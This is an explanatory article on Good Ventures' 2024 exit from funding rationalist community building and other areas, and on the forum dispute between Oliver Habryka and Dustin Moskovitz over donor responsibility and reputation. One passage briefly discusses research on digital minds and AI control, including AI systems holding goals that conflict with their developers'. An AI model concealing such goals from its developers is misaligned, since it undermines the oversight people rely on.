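# Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from rationalist projects and the dispute between Oliver Habryka and Dustin Moskovitz

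## What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes mainly from Facebook, which he co-founded. It is by far the largest donor to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In June 2024 the foundation announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas. It did not list them, but they included work to build the rationalist community, the people and institutions that grew up around the website LessWrong and share an interest in sound reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, which was one of the organisations that lost funding. He argued with Moskovitz about the decision on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and kept making his case elsewhere into the following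 year. Much of their disagreement is about how responsible a donor is for the people he funds.

### How money reached a grantee

Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's account of a conversation with Tuna. A separate organisation, Open Philanthropy, does the research. Tuna and Moskovitz co-founded it, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. A staff member there investigates a possible grant and submits it for internal review. If the proposal passes, Open Philanthropy recommends the grant to Good Ventures, which pays for it.

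Habryka wrote in November 2024 that Good Ventures had almost never rejected a recommendation from Open Philanthropy, so people came to say that Open Philanthropy "funded" a charity when it had only recommended funding it. He was replying to *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), a post by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, and Muehlhauser agreed that people should drop the phrase. The phrase still causes confusion, because readers who treat the two organisations as one cannot tell which of them decided on a given cut.

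Open Philanthropy could in principle take a proposal to other donors. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), attributed its independence from Good Ventures largely to a long-standing ambition to serve many donors. Other donors accounted for about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024. But that figure covers every cause, and the year's main joint effort was a fund against lead poisoning, which would not support a rationalist website. More relevantly, Muehlhauser said that in a single year Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to organisations working on global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding some of those organisations. He added that these donors turn down most of what Open Philanthropy suggests.

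Lightcone had entered this system as a catastrophic-risk grantee. It is based in Berkeley, where it runs Lighthaven, a conference campus. It also helped build the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme financed mainly by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, uses to divide up its money. (In 2026 Lightcone opened a similar process to other donors, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.) In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended two general-support grants to Lightcone, together worth $4.5 million over two years. It described Lightcone's projects as concerned with human rationality and the long-term future, and gave the LessWrong forum and a shared office as examples.

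Neither of those is AI safety research. Open Philanthropy placed the grants in its programme for growing the community of people who work on catastrophic risks. The indirect case for them was that a field needs places where its members can meet, read one another and argue, and that many people in AI safety did so on LessWrong. Whether a funder finds that persuasive depends a lot on what it thinks of the community.

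### The announcement of June 2024

Good Ventures did not name the areas it was leaving, which it called sub-causes, but said they made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme. It had already told the grantees immediately affected, and it apologised to them. It said that by default it would not take on new causes in the near term, though it expected its giving in existing areas to keep growing. It also said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

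The foundation said the choice did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and cited its leaders' limited time and energy. Moskovitz went much further in his own explanation on the forum.

In his exchange with Muehlhauser, Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. The exits made up less than 5% of that, or less than $30 million a year if his estimate is right. Cuts that were small for Good Ventures could still be large for a recipient. Wild Animal Initiative, a research nonprofit, had been getting about half its budget through Open Philanthropy.

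The percentages measure only grants that Good Ventures was already making, so they also leave out causes it had never funded, however much Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to enter them.

Berger posted the news on the EA Forum on 14 June 2024 in *An update from Good Ventures*. He apologised to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. He said the two organisations remained closely aligned and that Good Ventures had no plans to leave any overall focus area soon. But he called the episode a reminder that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially in work on catastrophic risks.

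Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for recommending any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth". In this dispute, the word covers the funders' time, energy, attention and political influence, but not their money. A good, inexpensive project could therefore be turned down if Tuna and Moskovitz were likely to have to think about it, explain it or defend it. Berger said other donors should expect to find better unfunded opportunities than before. Asked in the comments whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, he answered that staff had never been completely free to do so and would now face somewhat more constraints. He confirmed that Good Ventures had not been deferring to Open Philanthropy's view of the benefits and drawbacks.

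### The areas, and how each is known

Forum users immediately asked for a list of what Good Ventures had stopped funding. Five months later, Toby Tremlett noted in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024) that there was still no list, and he invited organisations to say what had happened to them. Their answers, some grant records and a few remarks by the people involved make it possible to reconstruct part of the list, though the evidence is much better for some items than for others.

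Wild animal welfare is the best documented of the areas Good Ventures stopped funding. In July 2024 Good Ventures granted $200,000 to a university programme on the subject. The grant record, *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)*, describes this as an "exit grant", a last payment that gives an organisation time to replace a departing funder. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, written for prospective donors to Wild Animal Initiative, attributes the exit to Good Ventures' requirement that Open Philanthropy leave the field. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, planned to fill the gap through at least the end of 2026.

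Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had used Good Ventures' money to study the welfare of shrimp and farmed insects, reported that the foundation had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Moskovitz had already given insect welfare as an example of an area he would rather leave to a donor who felt strongly about it.

Berger named only one area in June 2024: digital minds, or research on whether AI systems could have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake. He presented it as a possible new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures did not plan to fund, rather than an existing area it was leaving. That distinction is less clear in practice, because Rethink Priorities thought it had also lost significant funding for work on digital sentience, though it called its estimate speculative.

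Confirmation about AI policy came later, in November 2024, when Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He did not say which kinds. Habryka had made a much broader claim, that Open Philanthropy would fund no policy work even slightly to the right of centre, though he allowed that explicitly bipartisan groups could still get money. Muehlhauser said the real boundary was fuzzy and far from that. He also thought the exclusion should change few people's plans, because the donors he advised had millions of dollars available for such work but too few promising proposals. Habryka did not believe this.

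Rationality community building, the item at the centre of the dispute, has the least official documentation. Neither Good Ventures nor Berger mentioned it in June 2024. The best evidence is Moskovitz's comments under Berger's post, where he advised the rationality community to find funders who believed more sincerely in its way of doing things, and said he no longer wanted to be responsible for it. The comments establish that he was withdrawing support, but not exactly what he would stop funding.

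A commenter replying to Tremlett's question reposted Habryka's long list of people and organisations that, in his view, could no longer get money through Open Philanthropy. It includes Lightcone, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning, and SPARC and ESPR, two summer camps for gifted students. Habryka labelled the comment as speculation but said he was confident of the broad trends. The list is a poor guide to what Good Ventures did in 2024 because it mixes causes. Habryka attributed the Alignment Research Center's lack of funding to conflicts of interest, and he was guessing about several other groups.

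The same area came up in the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, an April 2025 podcast episode in which Habryka set out his complaints. One listener took him to be saying that Open Philanthropy would happily support rationality community building, AI welfare, right-wing policy work and invertebrate welfare if Good Ventures allowed it. Habryka objected to the implied praise, because he thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even apart from its main donor, but he did not dispute the list of areas.

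Of the areas Good Ventures reportedly stopped funding, gene editing has the weakest evidence. It appears in one forum comment that cites no source, and the commenter was unsure how far the exclusion went.

### Lightcone's two losses

Lightcone lost its funding in two steps, although people often describe the loss as a single event in 2024. Open Philanthropy took the first step about a year earlier.

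In 2023 Open Philanthropy again recommended two grants to Lightcone, this time worth $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did. The total was about a third lower than in 2022, but both sets of grants ran for two years and overlapped, so the totals do not show how much Lightcone received in any given year.

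Habryka complains about how Open Philanthropy handled this first step. He says that after six months of delays, its staff told Lightcone without warning that they had no interest in any project except LessWrong, when he still expected to explain his plans. Largely for this reason, he stopped most of his work on Lightspeed Grants, a programme he had designed so that donors besides Tallinn could give money through it.

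LessWrong could still get money after that decision, but the second step ended that. In the June 2024 discussion, Habryka wrote that, judging by an email he had received and what he had heard from others, Open Philanthropy could no longer make grants to Lightcone. He called the policy a blacklist. Moskovitz resented the word but did not contradict Habryka's account of the policy, and replied that "broad strokes" had been necessary.

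The June 2024 announcement therefore does not account for all of Lightcone's loss. The 2023 exit and the 2024 announcement may have a common cause. According to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka dates Moskovitz's growing concern with reputation to between mid-2023 and early 2024, and the start of that range is close to the 2023 exit. But Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the exit when it recorded the grants, and a link to Good Ventures remains conjecture.

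### What has reopened since

On 1 October 2025 Berger wrote in an update to the forum discussion that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale choices matter most for humanity's long-run future. For the time being, it would judge proposals in these other areas case by case. Berger played down the change, since Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors.

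The update is also evidence about the original exits. Berger's announcement of a wider range of right-of-centre policy work implies that the range had been narrower before, and his June 2024 post had not mentioned macrostrategy. In the update, he did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or rationality community building. His phrase "couple other smaller areas" could cover work he did not name, but nobody at either organisation has publicly said that it includes work like Lightcone's.

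Berger reported in his annual letter that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice what came from such donors the year before. Good Ventures increased its own giving again in 2026, for global health and wellbeing, in what Coefficient Giving calls a "one-off surge". Although money has not been the obstacle, neither organisation appears to have announced a return to funding rationality community building by December 2026.

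## Why Moskovitz withdrew

Moskovitz never set out his reasons in one place. He gave them in replies to critics under Berger's post, and he had described the moral outlook behind them some months earlier in a Medium essay on philanthropy. He later deleted his forum account, so the site now labels his comments anonymous, as it does some by other people. A saved copy of his profile confirms that he wrote several of the most important ones. Most of the rest are easy to identify, because the writer speaks as a founder of Good Ventures or readers quoted them under his name.

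Moskovitz said he would not explain specific decisions because extra information gave people more to attack. He later clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to argue about where the boundaries lay. His comments therefore explain the general policy better than they explain any individual cut.

### Costs other than money

Moskovitz described the funders' bandwidth, including their capacity for stress, as "more finite than capital". While the foundation was expanding, the money had felt almost infinite, and he and his colleagues had assumed everything else was too. He then found that each new area added to the strain. He wrote that he had deferred "for a really long time, until it became too much".

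He gave two examples. One was his anxiety about retribution for national political work, which he described as a stressful sideline in 2024. He presented this as a burden he would accept because he believed in the work, not as a reason for the exits. The other was insect welfare. Resources spent on insects could have gone to chickens, cows or pigs, and after long thought he was still not convinced that insects were the better choice. The sums were small, but the number of small areas like this within farm animal welfare kept growing, and he found it harder to put energy into causes he had doubts about.

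Moskovitz said Good Ventures made its cuts roughly where low conviction coincided with the "highest pain potential". This helps answer a forum user's question about why research on digital minds should use up more bandwidth than technical AI safety research. AI safety probably took far more of Moskovitz's time, and he said it already kept him more than fully occupied, but he wanted to spend his time there.

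Moskovitz had low conviction about the abandoned areas, but he told Habryka that he generally believed they were all valuable, at least in expectation, meaning on average across the ways they might turn out. Habryka had guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the areas were valuable.

Another commenter asked why Good Ventures, which had already handed most of its grantmaking work to Open Philanthropy, could not hand over these burdens as well. Moskovitz's answer to a different proposal partly explains why.

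### Answering for what grantees do

A forum user suggested that Good Ventures give a large lump sum to a legally independent organisation as an endowment and let it choose its own grants. If that organisation funded something strange, Good Ventures could say it had not made the decision. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that excuse. He had come to agree that people would hold Good Ventures responsible for whatever followed from its grants, even if others made the decisions.

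As evidence, Moskovitz cited a 2019 grant that Good Ventures had made, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and he did not vote in the recall election that removed Boudin from office. Even so, he wrote, people in San Francisco knew Good Ventures as a supporter of Boudin and largely reviled it for it. A public statement setting out the facts helped only a little.

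An endowment would leave Good Ventures in the same position. The group that backed Boudin was already independent and chose to back him years after the grant, but people still traced the money back. This is only one case, and a fight over a prosecutor probably creates more hostility than most grants would. Still, Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Good Ventures' reputation. He favoured one anyway because it would make funding more diverse, though he disapproved of adding intermediaries just to hide a donor's connection to a project. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if no other donors had appeared by then.

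He much preferred to find those donors. When Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving heavily to effective altruism, Moskovitz hoped the movement would have several large funders. After FTX collapsed in 2022, he became "quite fixated" on the problem again. But he also said that having another foundation around had not protected his reputation, because outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

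One commenter similarly argued that other funders might care less than Good Ventures about the movement's public image, and that journalists would keep describing Lighthaven as an effective altruist venue whoever paid for it. Moskovitz conceded that spreading grants across donors reduces only some of the risks, some of the time. He put more weight on sharing the work of making decisions, persuading people and defending the results. This part of his case is more convincing, because another donor can take over much of that work but cannot stop the public from blaming him.

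### Decoupling and the Manifest conference

Moskovitz objected to the rationalist community in particular because of "decoupling", the habit of judging a claim, or a person's work on one subject, separately from the person's views on other subjects. He said he agreed in spirit with following arguments wherever they lead, but not with how rationalists practised it. Over time it had come to seem to him like a purity test, in which the community would welcome people with the most fringe opinions as long as they held at least one view that was both unpopular and true. He preferred to pick out the true, unpopular views he thought mattered most and support those.

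This objection applies more to community building than to research. A donor can judge a research paper, but paying for a forum or a venue also supports its rules about who is welcome. Moskovitz thought that rationalists made room for such people even in spaces where they were guests. He wrote that he could not control which norms effective altruists chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

Many readers connected these remarks with Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. *Come to Manifest 2024* announced the festival for 7–9 June at Lighthaven. On 16 June the *Guardian* published an article about Lightcone and Manifest that criticised some of the speakers for alleged links to racism and eugenics. One attendee compared the event to a family reunion in Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* and called the reporting lamentable. Another agreed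 in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* that the event had given a platform to many problematic people, but reported seeing no strong evidence of wrongdoing by Lightcone's staff.

An organiser explained the invitations in *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024). He had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests himself, and asked critics to blame him, not Lighthaven. He looked for notable people with something interesting to share, which he thought mattered much more than whether they had "skeletons in their closet". He did not endorse all their views. A couple of months before the event, the organisers worried that they had invited too many controversial people, and he looked for warm and gracious guests to balance them.

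This is decoupling in practice. In the replies, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank wrote that he would normally be enthusiastic about Manifest but stayed away because of some of the people there. An attendee answered that he valued his conversations with one of the speakers in question, and that if the forecaster would come only without that speaker, he would rather the forecaster stayed at home. An event that tries not to exclude anyone for their opinions may therefore still lose people who object to some of those opinions. Moskovitz had a similar worry about the wider movement, which he saw becoming less and less appealing to other funders.

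It is less clear that rationalists were to blame. Nathan Young, a forum user, told Moskovitz that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one, and that LessWrong was about as provocative as the EA Forum. Moskovitz replied with his remark about guest spaces. He added that a forum post from the previous week was a stark example, but he did not name it, so other readers had to guess which one he meant.

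The dates make it unlikely that Manifest was decisive, though some commenters infer that it was, and one wrote in 2025 that Moskovitz had seemed to allude to it as the last straw. The festival ended five days before Berger's post, and by then Good Ventures had already told the grantees who were immediately affected. The *Guardian* article appeared two days after the post, and Open Philanthropy's exit grant to Lightcone dates from 2023. A longer-standing worry about such events remains possible, since there had been an earlier Manifest, and the controversy may well have affected how Moskovitz explained a decision he had already made.

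The financial connection to Manifest was also indirect. Good Ventures had supported the organisation that owned the venue, and the venue had rented space to organisers who chose their own speakers. A Manifest organiser later said that the event had never received money from Open Philanthropy, and guessed that its choice of speakers had come to seem too great a reputational risk. In a forum discussion of the *Guardian* article *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties*, a commenter speaking for Lighthaven said that it generally rented to anyone who paid enough, and that it had made money on Manifest.

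Whether that amounts to paying for the speakers depends on how far a donor's responsibility extends. Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up to find someone he loathed "getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform". He did not say whom he meant, but if he had Lighthaven in mind, he was holding himself responsible for a choice several steps away from his own, much as the public had held him responsible over Boudin.

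### Why he did not choose grant by grant

A funder with these worries could still have kept funding the rationalist projects it liked, which is roughly what Habryka asked for. He wanted Open Philanthropy, or Moskovitz himself if he had the time, to judge whether Lightcone's work reduced the risks from AI.

Moskovitz replied that time was the problem. He could not know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust it by default. Good Ventures had started by trying to "take a scalpel to the problem", but he could not match his first impressions of grants to their outcomes well enough for that to work. He also said he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough.

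If Moskovitz was right about all this, a broad cut was the only option left, because he could not tell good grants from bad ones in advance. He did not have time to investigate each one, could not rely on his first impressions, and no longer had enough confidence in his advisers. Leaving the whole area would solve his problem, but it would also end his funding for good projects.

Moskovitz wrote that, after much introspection, he preferred to "leave potential value on the table". He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value), conceding that supporting it might well do more good than harm on average.

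That is an unusual statement from effective altruism's largest donor, because the movement generally treats expected value as the main reason to fund something. It is less surprising given his Medium essay, in which he called utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best overall consequences, an intellectual "North Star". But he said that in daily life he mostly deferred to something closer to virtue ethics, and to side constraints, which are limits on what a person may do even for a good result. Someone with that outlook can decline to support a community without first showing that it does harm.

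However, the essay does not say which duty he would have broken by continuing to fund rationalists. Nor did he give the forum an example of a rationalist grant that had looked good at first and turned out badly, or of a recommendation that had made him lose trust in Open Philanthropy. He had reasons for keeping such details private, but without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether choosing grant by grant was impossible or whether Good Ventures gave up on it too early.

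### Reputation or responsibility

Habryka guessed in the thread that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about grants that could damage their public reputation, or that were "weird" in ways that might create more problems for them. Moskovitz first called this "basically right", adding that the problems affected the movement's brand as well as the two of them. He later withdrew his agreement because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He had taken "weird" to cover problems other than reputation, but readers paraphrased him as talking only about public relations. Habryka said that he had not meant only public relations either.

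Moskovitz then called "PR risk" an unnecessarily narrow way to think about the decision. But some of his own arguments were about the movement's public image. He worried, for example, that research on digital minds would encourage the idea that AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when it could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He later said he had raised this point to show that his motives were not all selfish, and that he did think digital minds deserved moral concern.

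The cuts were oddly targeted if reputation was the main motive. One commenter pointed out that nearly all the bad press about effective altruism in the previous year had concerned FTX and AI risk, while the areas Good Ventures was leaving had attracted very little. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention, but said he came from the "less is less" school of PR.

One way to separate the two motives is to ask which of Moskovitz's concerns would remain if nobody ever found out who had paid. The trouble over Boudin would disappear, and so would the *Terminator* problem, at least for Good Ventures. He would still have doubts about insect welfare, because he would be giving attention to a cause he was not convinced by, and he would still dislike having paid for a platform for someone he loathed. He told Habryka that he was only trying to "get back into integrity" with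 his own values, which has little to do with what other people think. Anxiety about political retribution falls between the two motives, since it depends on other people knowing but is a fear of retaliation more than of a bad reputation.

The same disagreement resurfaced in 2025 in the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. A LessWrong commenter objected that the episode's emphasis on reputation lost important nuance, mostly in a way that made Moskovitz look bad, and collected quotations in which he had rejected that description. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had expressed frustration with particular misreadings but had confirmed the broad picture. Someone else suggested that Moskovitz cared less about reputation than about what it provides, such as political influence and freedom from distraction.

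Habryka's own summary in the 2024 thread was closer to what Moskovitz had said. Habryka wrote that Moskovitz lost social and political capital when he funded something he did not endorse, and felt he had to defend it, which he had little time to do. Another commenter thought Moskovitz had a more principled motive, the belief that being responsible for the consequences of one's actions matters in itself. Moskovitz replied that what he endorsed explained some of his decision but not all of it.

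The commenter who saw Manifest as the last straw also thought that Moskovitz mainly did not want to be morally responsible for supporting racism, and that people cite reputation to avoid a long argument about it. The commenter admitted to knowing little of the background, and Moskovitz did not give racism as his reason in the exchange. His remarks about fringe opinions and platforms are compatible with this reading but too vague to confirm it.

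Moskovitz said he could not escape responsibility for grantees "reputationally or otherwise", so reputation was clearly part of his reasoning, though probably not all of it. The distinction matters to a group like Lightcone. Better press or a less visible grant might win back a donor who cares only about his public image, but would not satisfy one who objects to what his money supports even when nobody else knows about it.

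## Habryka's objections and the replies to them

Habryka argued directly with Moskovitz in the comments on Berger's EA Forum post. He went further on LessWrong, where he was mostly talking to other people. He accepted that the money was Moskovitz's to spend, but objected to how Good Ventures had drawn its boundaries and to the effects he expected this to have on everyone else.

### Exclusion by association

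Habryka argued on LessWrong that when a funder leaves a field, a group that works in several fields should still be able to get money for the others. He said Good Ventures had instead excluded groups associated with certain ideas or communities, however cost-effective the rest of their work was. His main example was Lightcone, which he believed had helped thousands of people who work on AI safety. AI safety remained a priority for Good Ventures, but Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend a grant to Lightcone.

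A reader asked which organisations had lost all their funding because of one part of their work. Habryka said he had no long list, but named Lightcone, the camps SPARC and ESPR, and Czech groups that build AI safety and rationality communities. He said other organisations had told him they had received strong hints that they might lose all their funding if they entered an excluded area. He also said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed that the policy was more like a blacklist, with occasional exceptions for groups that did very little work in those areas. He did not name the staff, but he thought they would confirm this to anyone who asked.

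Most of these examples are weaker evidence of a ban on whole organisations than they look, because a group that exists mainly to build the rationalist community would also lose its money if Good Ventures only stopped funding that field. We can distinguish the two only by looking at a group with substantial other work, and Lightcone is Habryka's clearest example. Rethink Priorities worked in several of the abandoned areas, and in answer to Tremlett's question it described losing money for those subjects, not a ban on the whole organisation.

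Another LessWrong reader suspected that there was no blacklist, only a small field with few exciting grants and a funder with two technical AI safety grantmakers. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy was by far the field's biggest funder, with roughly $50 million a year for technical work alone. Moskovitz's comments also count against this theory.

Moskovitz took the talk of a blacklist as an accusation of lying, because Good Ventures had said it was narrowing its focus. Habryka said he had not meant that, and that he thought both of them cared deeply about not lying. Moskovitz then suggested that nobody had lied, and that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to remove enough of the areas causing problems. Habryka called this reasonable, though he thought Berger's post should have made the nature of the policy clearer. He was harsher on LessWrong, where he called the announcement "quite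 misleading".

Habryka also argued that a donor does not have to belong to a community, or approve of how it is organised, to fund it. He added that if Moskovitz was right about the rationalists' faults, those faults would show up as a lack of impact. This argument works well against a donor who thinks a community is ineffective, but less well against Moskovitz, who had said he would give up some impact to stop being responsible for the community.

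### Responsibility for a platform

On responsibility, Habryka replied more directly that working institutions for public discussion practically always give a platform to people their creators find despicable. He had himself found many people on LessWrong despicable, but saw it as his job to let other users form their own opinions of them. He also rejected Moskovitz's picture of decoupling and said that rationalists are extremely selective about whom they come to respect.

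Habryka also argued that donors are responsible for what they choose not to fund. Good Ventures was spending millions of dollars to grow effective altruism and AI safety. Habryka thought that if it neglected the places where those movements argue and coordinate, it would be like a manager who hires too many people and ignores the company's culture. In his view, Moskovitz could not end his responsibility by leaving, because he would share the blame for whatever went wrong without those institutions.

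Moskovitz answered that he had long taken for granted that he would not live by Habryka's values, and he did not address the analogy. He seems to have cared most about what his own money paid for. Someone who feels that way can accept that omissions have consequences and still mind them less than the consequences of what he funds.

Habryka also doubted that Moskovitz had to defend every grant. He wrote that people let billionaires spend fortunes on yachts without explanation, so they could probably tolerate some unexplained donations too. Moskovitz's experience over Chesa Boudin suggests that this comparison is too optimistic, because donations can attract political opposition that yachts don't. Habryka also warned that a donor who gives in to reputational threats will attract more of them. This is plausible, though he said he was less sure of it.

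### Pressure on researchers

Habryka thought AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions people may reach. He wanted funders to judge researchers on their consistency, the accuracy of their predictions and their record of finding new opportunities. He gave the example of digital minds, a field that the people he knew in it had chosen because of how they expected AI to develop. He thought their findings could affect decisions about AI control, the attempt to use AI systems safely even if they have harmful goals.

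Another commenter gave a more concrete example, in which developers might offer to pay AI systems for revealing goals that conflict with the developers' own. This would require some knowledge of what the systems want. A sceptic replied that a system would suspect a trick, and that lying to it would be easier than making an honest deal. Someone else thought most questions about digital minds could wait until more advanced AI could help answer them. Habryka wanted the decision to be based on arguments like these, about the merits of the research. Moskovitz did not rely on them, and said he was not claiming that the work was bad on balance.

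In a LessWrong comment that he labelled as speculation, Habryka described how a funder could apply pressure without any written rule. He said Open Philanthropy would never tell grantees to avoid controversy, because the instruction could itself cause a scandal. Grantees who failed to infer that they should avoid it would get less and less money. This is hard to test, since an outsider would see no instruction whether or not the pressure existed.

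Muehlhauser gave some counter-evidence in lukeprog's Quick takes. He said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including whether AI poses such risks at all. He added that several grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies, though he thought such criticism was too rare. He later posted a colleague's list of examples, but withdrew two journalists at Vox's Future Perfect because Open Philanthropy had never funded it. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy worked with its own critics, but guessed that Good Ventures was much less tolerant, especially of people who criticised it or Moskovitz in public. A list of people who criticise AI companies cannot show whether he was right.

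Moskovitz conceded that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", but said he had not intended one and would try to mitigate it. He was talking about how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, and he trusted Habryka's impression of that over his own because he did not work in their office. The concession is therefore not independent evidence, and it does not show that researchers outside Open Philanthropy had changed what they studied. Habryka offered to send him examples as he noticed them. Habryka's leading example is now much weaker, because Berger announced in October 2025 that Good Ventures was open to work on digital minds.

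### Whether unusual ideas attract donors

Both men wanted more donors, but they disagreed about what attracts them. Habryka named three existing donors: Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb. He thought they had come largely because of groups such as LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and because people were openly investigating strange questions about decision theory, animal suffering and the far future. He expected that if Good Ventures stopped supporting such work, there would be fewer donors like these and less respect from the people whose opinion mattered most.

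Moskovitz found it "pretty counterintuitive" that the three would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy. He thought a different approach could have built a much larger coalition, but admitted he had no good way to settle the question. He had watched the movement become less appealing to other funders, and he suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence about how attractive his own ideas were. Habryka agreed that he should update his views somewhat. He called his failure to persuade Moskovitz "crucial evidence" and said he cared about it a lot.

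Habryka and Moskovitz were partly answering different questions. Unusual ideas could have attracted Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb even if Open Philanthropy's grants made no difference to them. The same ideas could also have repelled more donors than they attracted, and Habryka's list cannot rule that out because it includes only people who came. Moskovitz did not name anyone who had stayed away, and neither man cited a donor's own explanation.

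A commenter who knew the animal welfare field gave better evidence for a related claim, that strange ideas can produce good projects. The commenter considered stunning shrimp before slaughter one of the most cost-effective interventions. It could get funding only because effective altruists were willing to explore odd questions, whereas other animal groups were already campaigning for chickens before effective altruists began funding such campaigns. The commenter also thought that Wild Animal Initiative had grown out of work that once looked like a serious risk to the movement's image, but that outsiders now saw it as an ordinary scientific research group.

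### The search for other funders

Habryka was particularly disappointed because he had worked for years to bring in other donors. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund that work and discouraged him from it several times, most notably over the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and more recently over Lightspeed Grants.

One commenter was puzzled by this, since Tallinn already wanted to give large sums through those programmes, and Open Philanthropy's money would not have made them more independent of Open Philanthropy. Habryka explained that Lightspeed was meant for other donors too, and that he had asked only for development and running costs, not for money to give away. He conceded that leaving the cost to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision", but said that the discouragement had mattered more than the refusal. He had heard most of it in casual conversations with staff and people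 close to them, so others would find it hard to check.

Another forum user supported the broader complaint, writing that many senior effective altruists had relied entirely on two funders and discouraged attempts to find more. The user regretted having argued against earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary.

Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have" dissuaded Habryka. He agreed that they had lost valuable time and energy, accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it, and told Habryka that they were "quite aligned" on this subject.

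They still disagreed about where a new donor should go. Habryka thought that anyone bringing more than about $200 million should set up a separate organisation, perhaps with some of Open Philanthropy's staff, because advisers who depended on Good Ventures would keep its preferences in mind. Moskovitz replied that his apparent power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and that he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board. A commenter thought Habryka was too pessimistic about the long run, since many think tanks started with a single funder and later advised several. Habryka has kept working on the problem, and *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, his conversation with the entrepreneur Austin Chen, is partly about how to build a better SFF.

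### Open Philanthropy's own judgement

Habryka disputed Berger's statement that staff would face "somewhat more constraints". He was confident that a staff survey would show that they expected a huge shift and thought they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger replied that he certainly agreed with "non-trivial", but that "huge" was a judgement call. Moskovitz added that the constraint existed only because the staff had nobody else to refer those grants to, and that Berger's colleagues were already talking to some possible donors.

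Berger's concession matters to anyone who judges projects by Open Philanthropy's choices, such as a donor who takes a rejection as a sign that a project is weak. Habryka argued in November 2024 that this inference had become unsafe. He also argued that Open Philanthropy's estimates would become less accurate wherever Good Ventures had strong opinions, because Open Philanthropy's staff could not keep disagreeing with their main funder for long.

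Muehlhauser said it had never been safe to infer a project's quality from Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund it, because staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never decided by majority vote. Habryka answered that until late 2023 staff had told him it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to reject a grant that most of them thought much better than average. Both may be right about the earlier period, since staff can disagree often even if the funder rarely rejects a grant that most of them strongly favour. On either account, other donors could learn little about a project's quality from a refusal in 2024.

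The argument over right-of-centre work also involved the same distinction between Open Philanthropy's views and its main donor's limits. Muehlhauser, who thought good proposals were scarcer than money, pointed out that Good Ventures funded plenty of people who worked with Republicans. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do this work. He knew of one or two such projects that had found funding, and thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had not considered those projects great opportunities.

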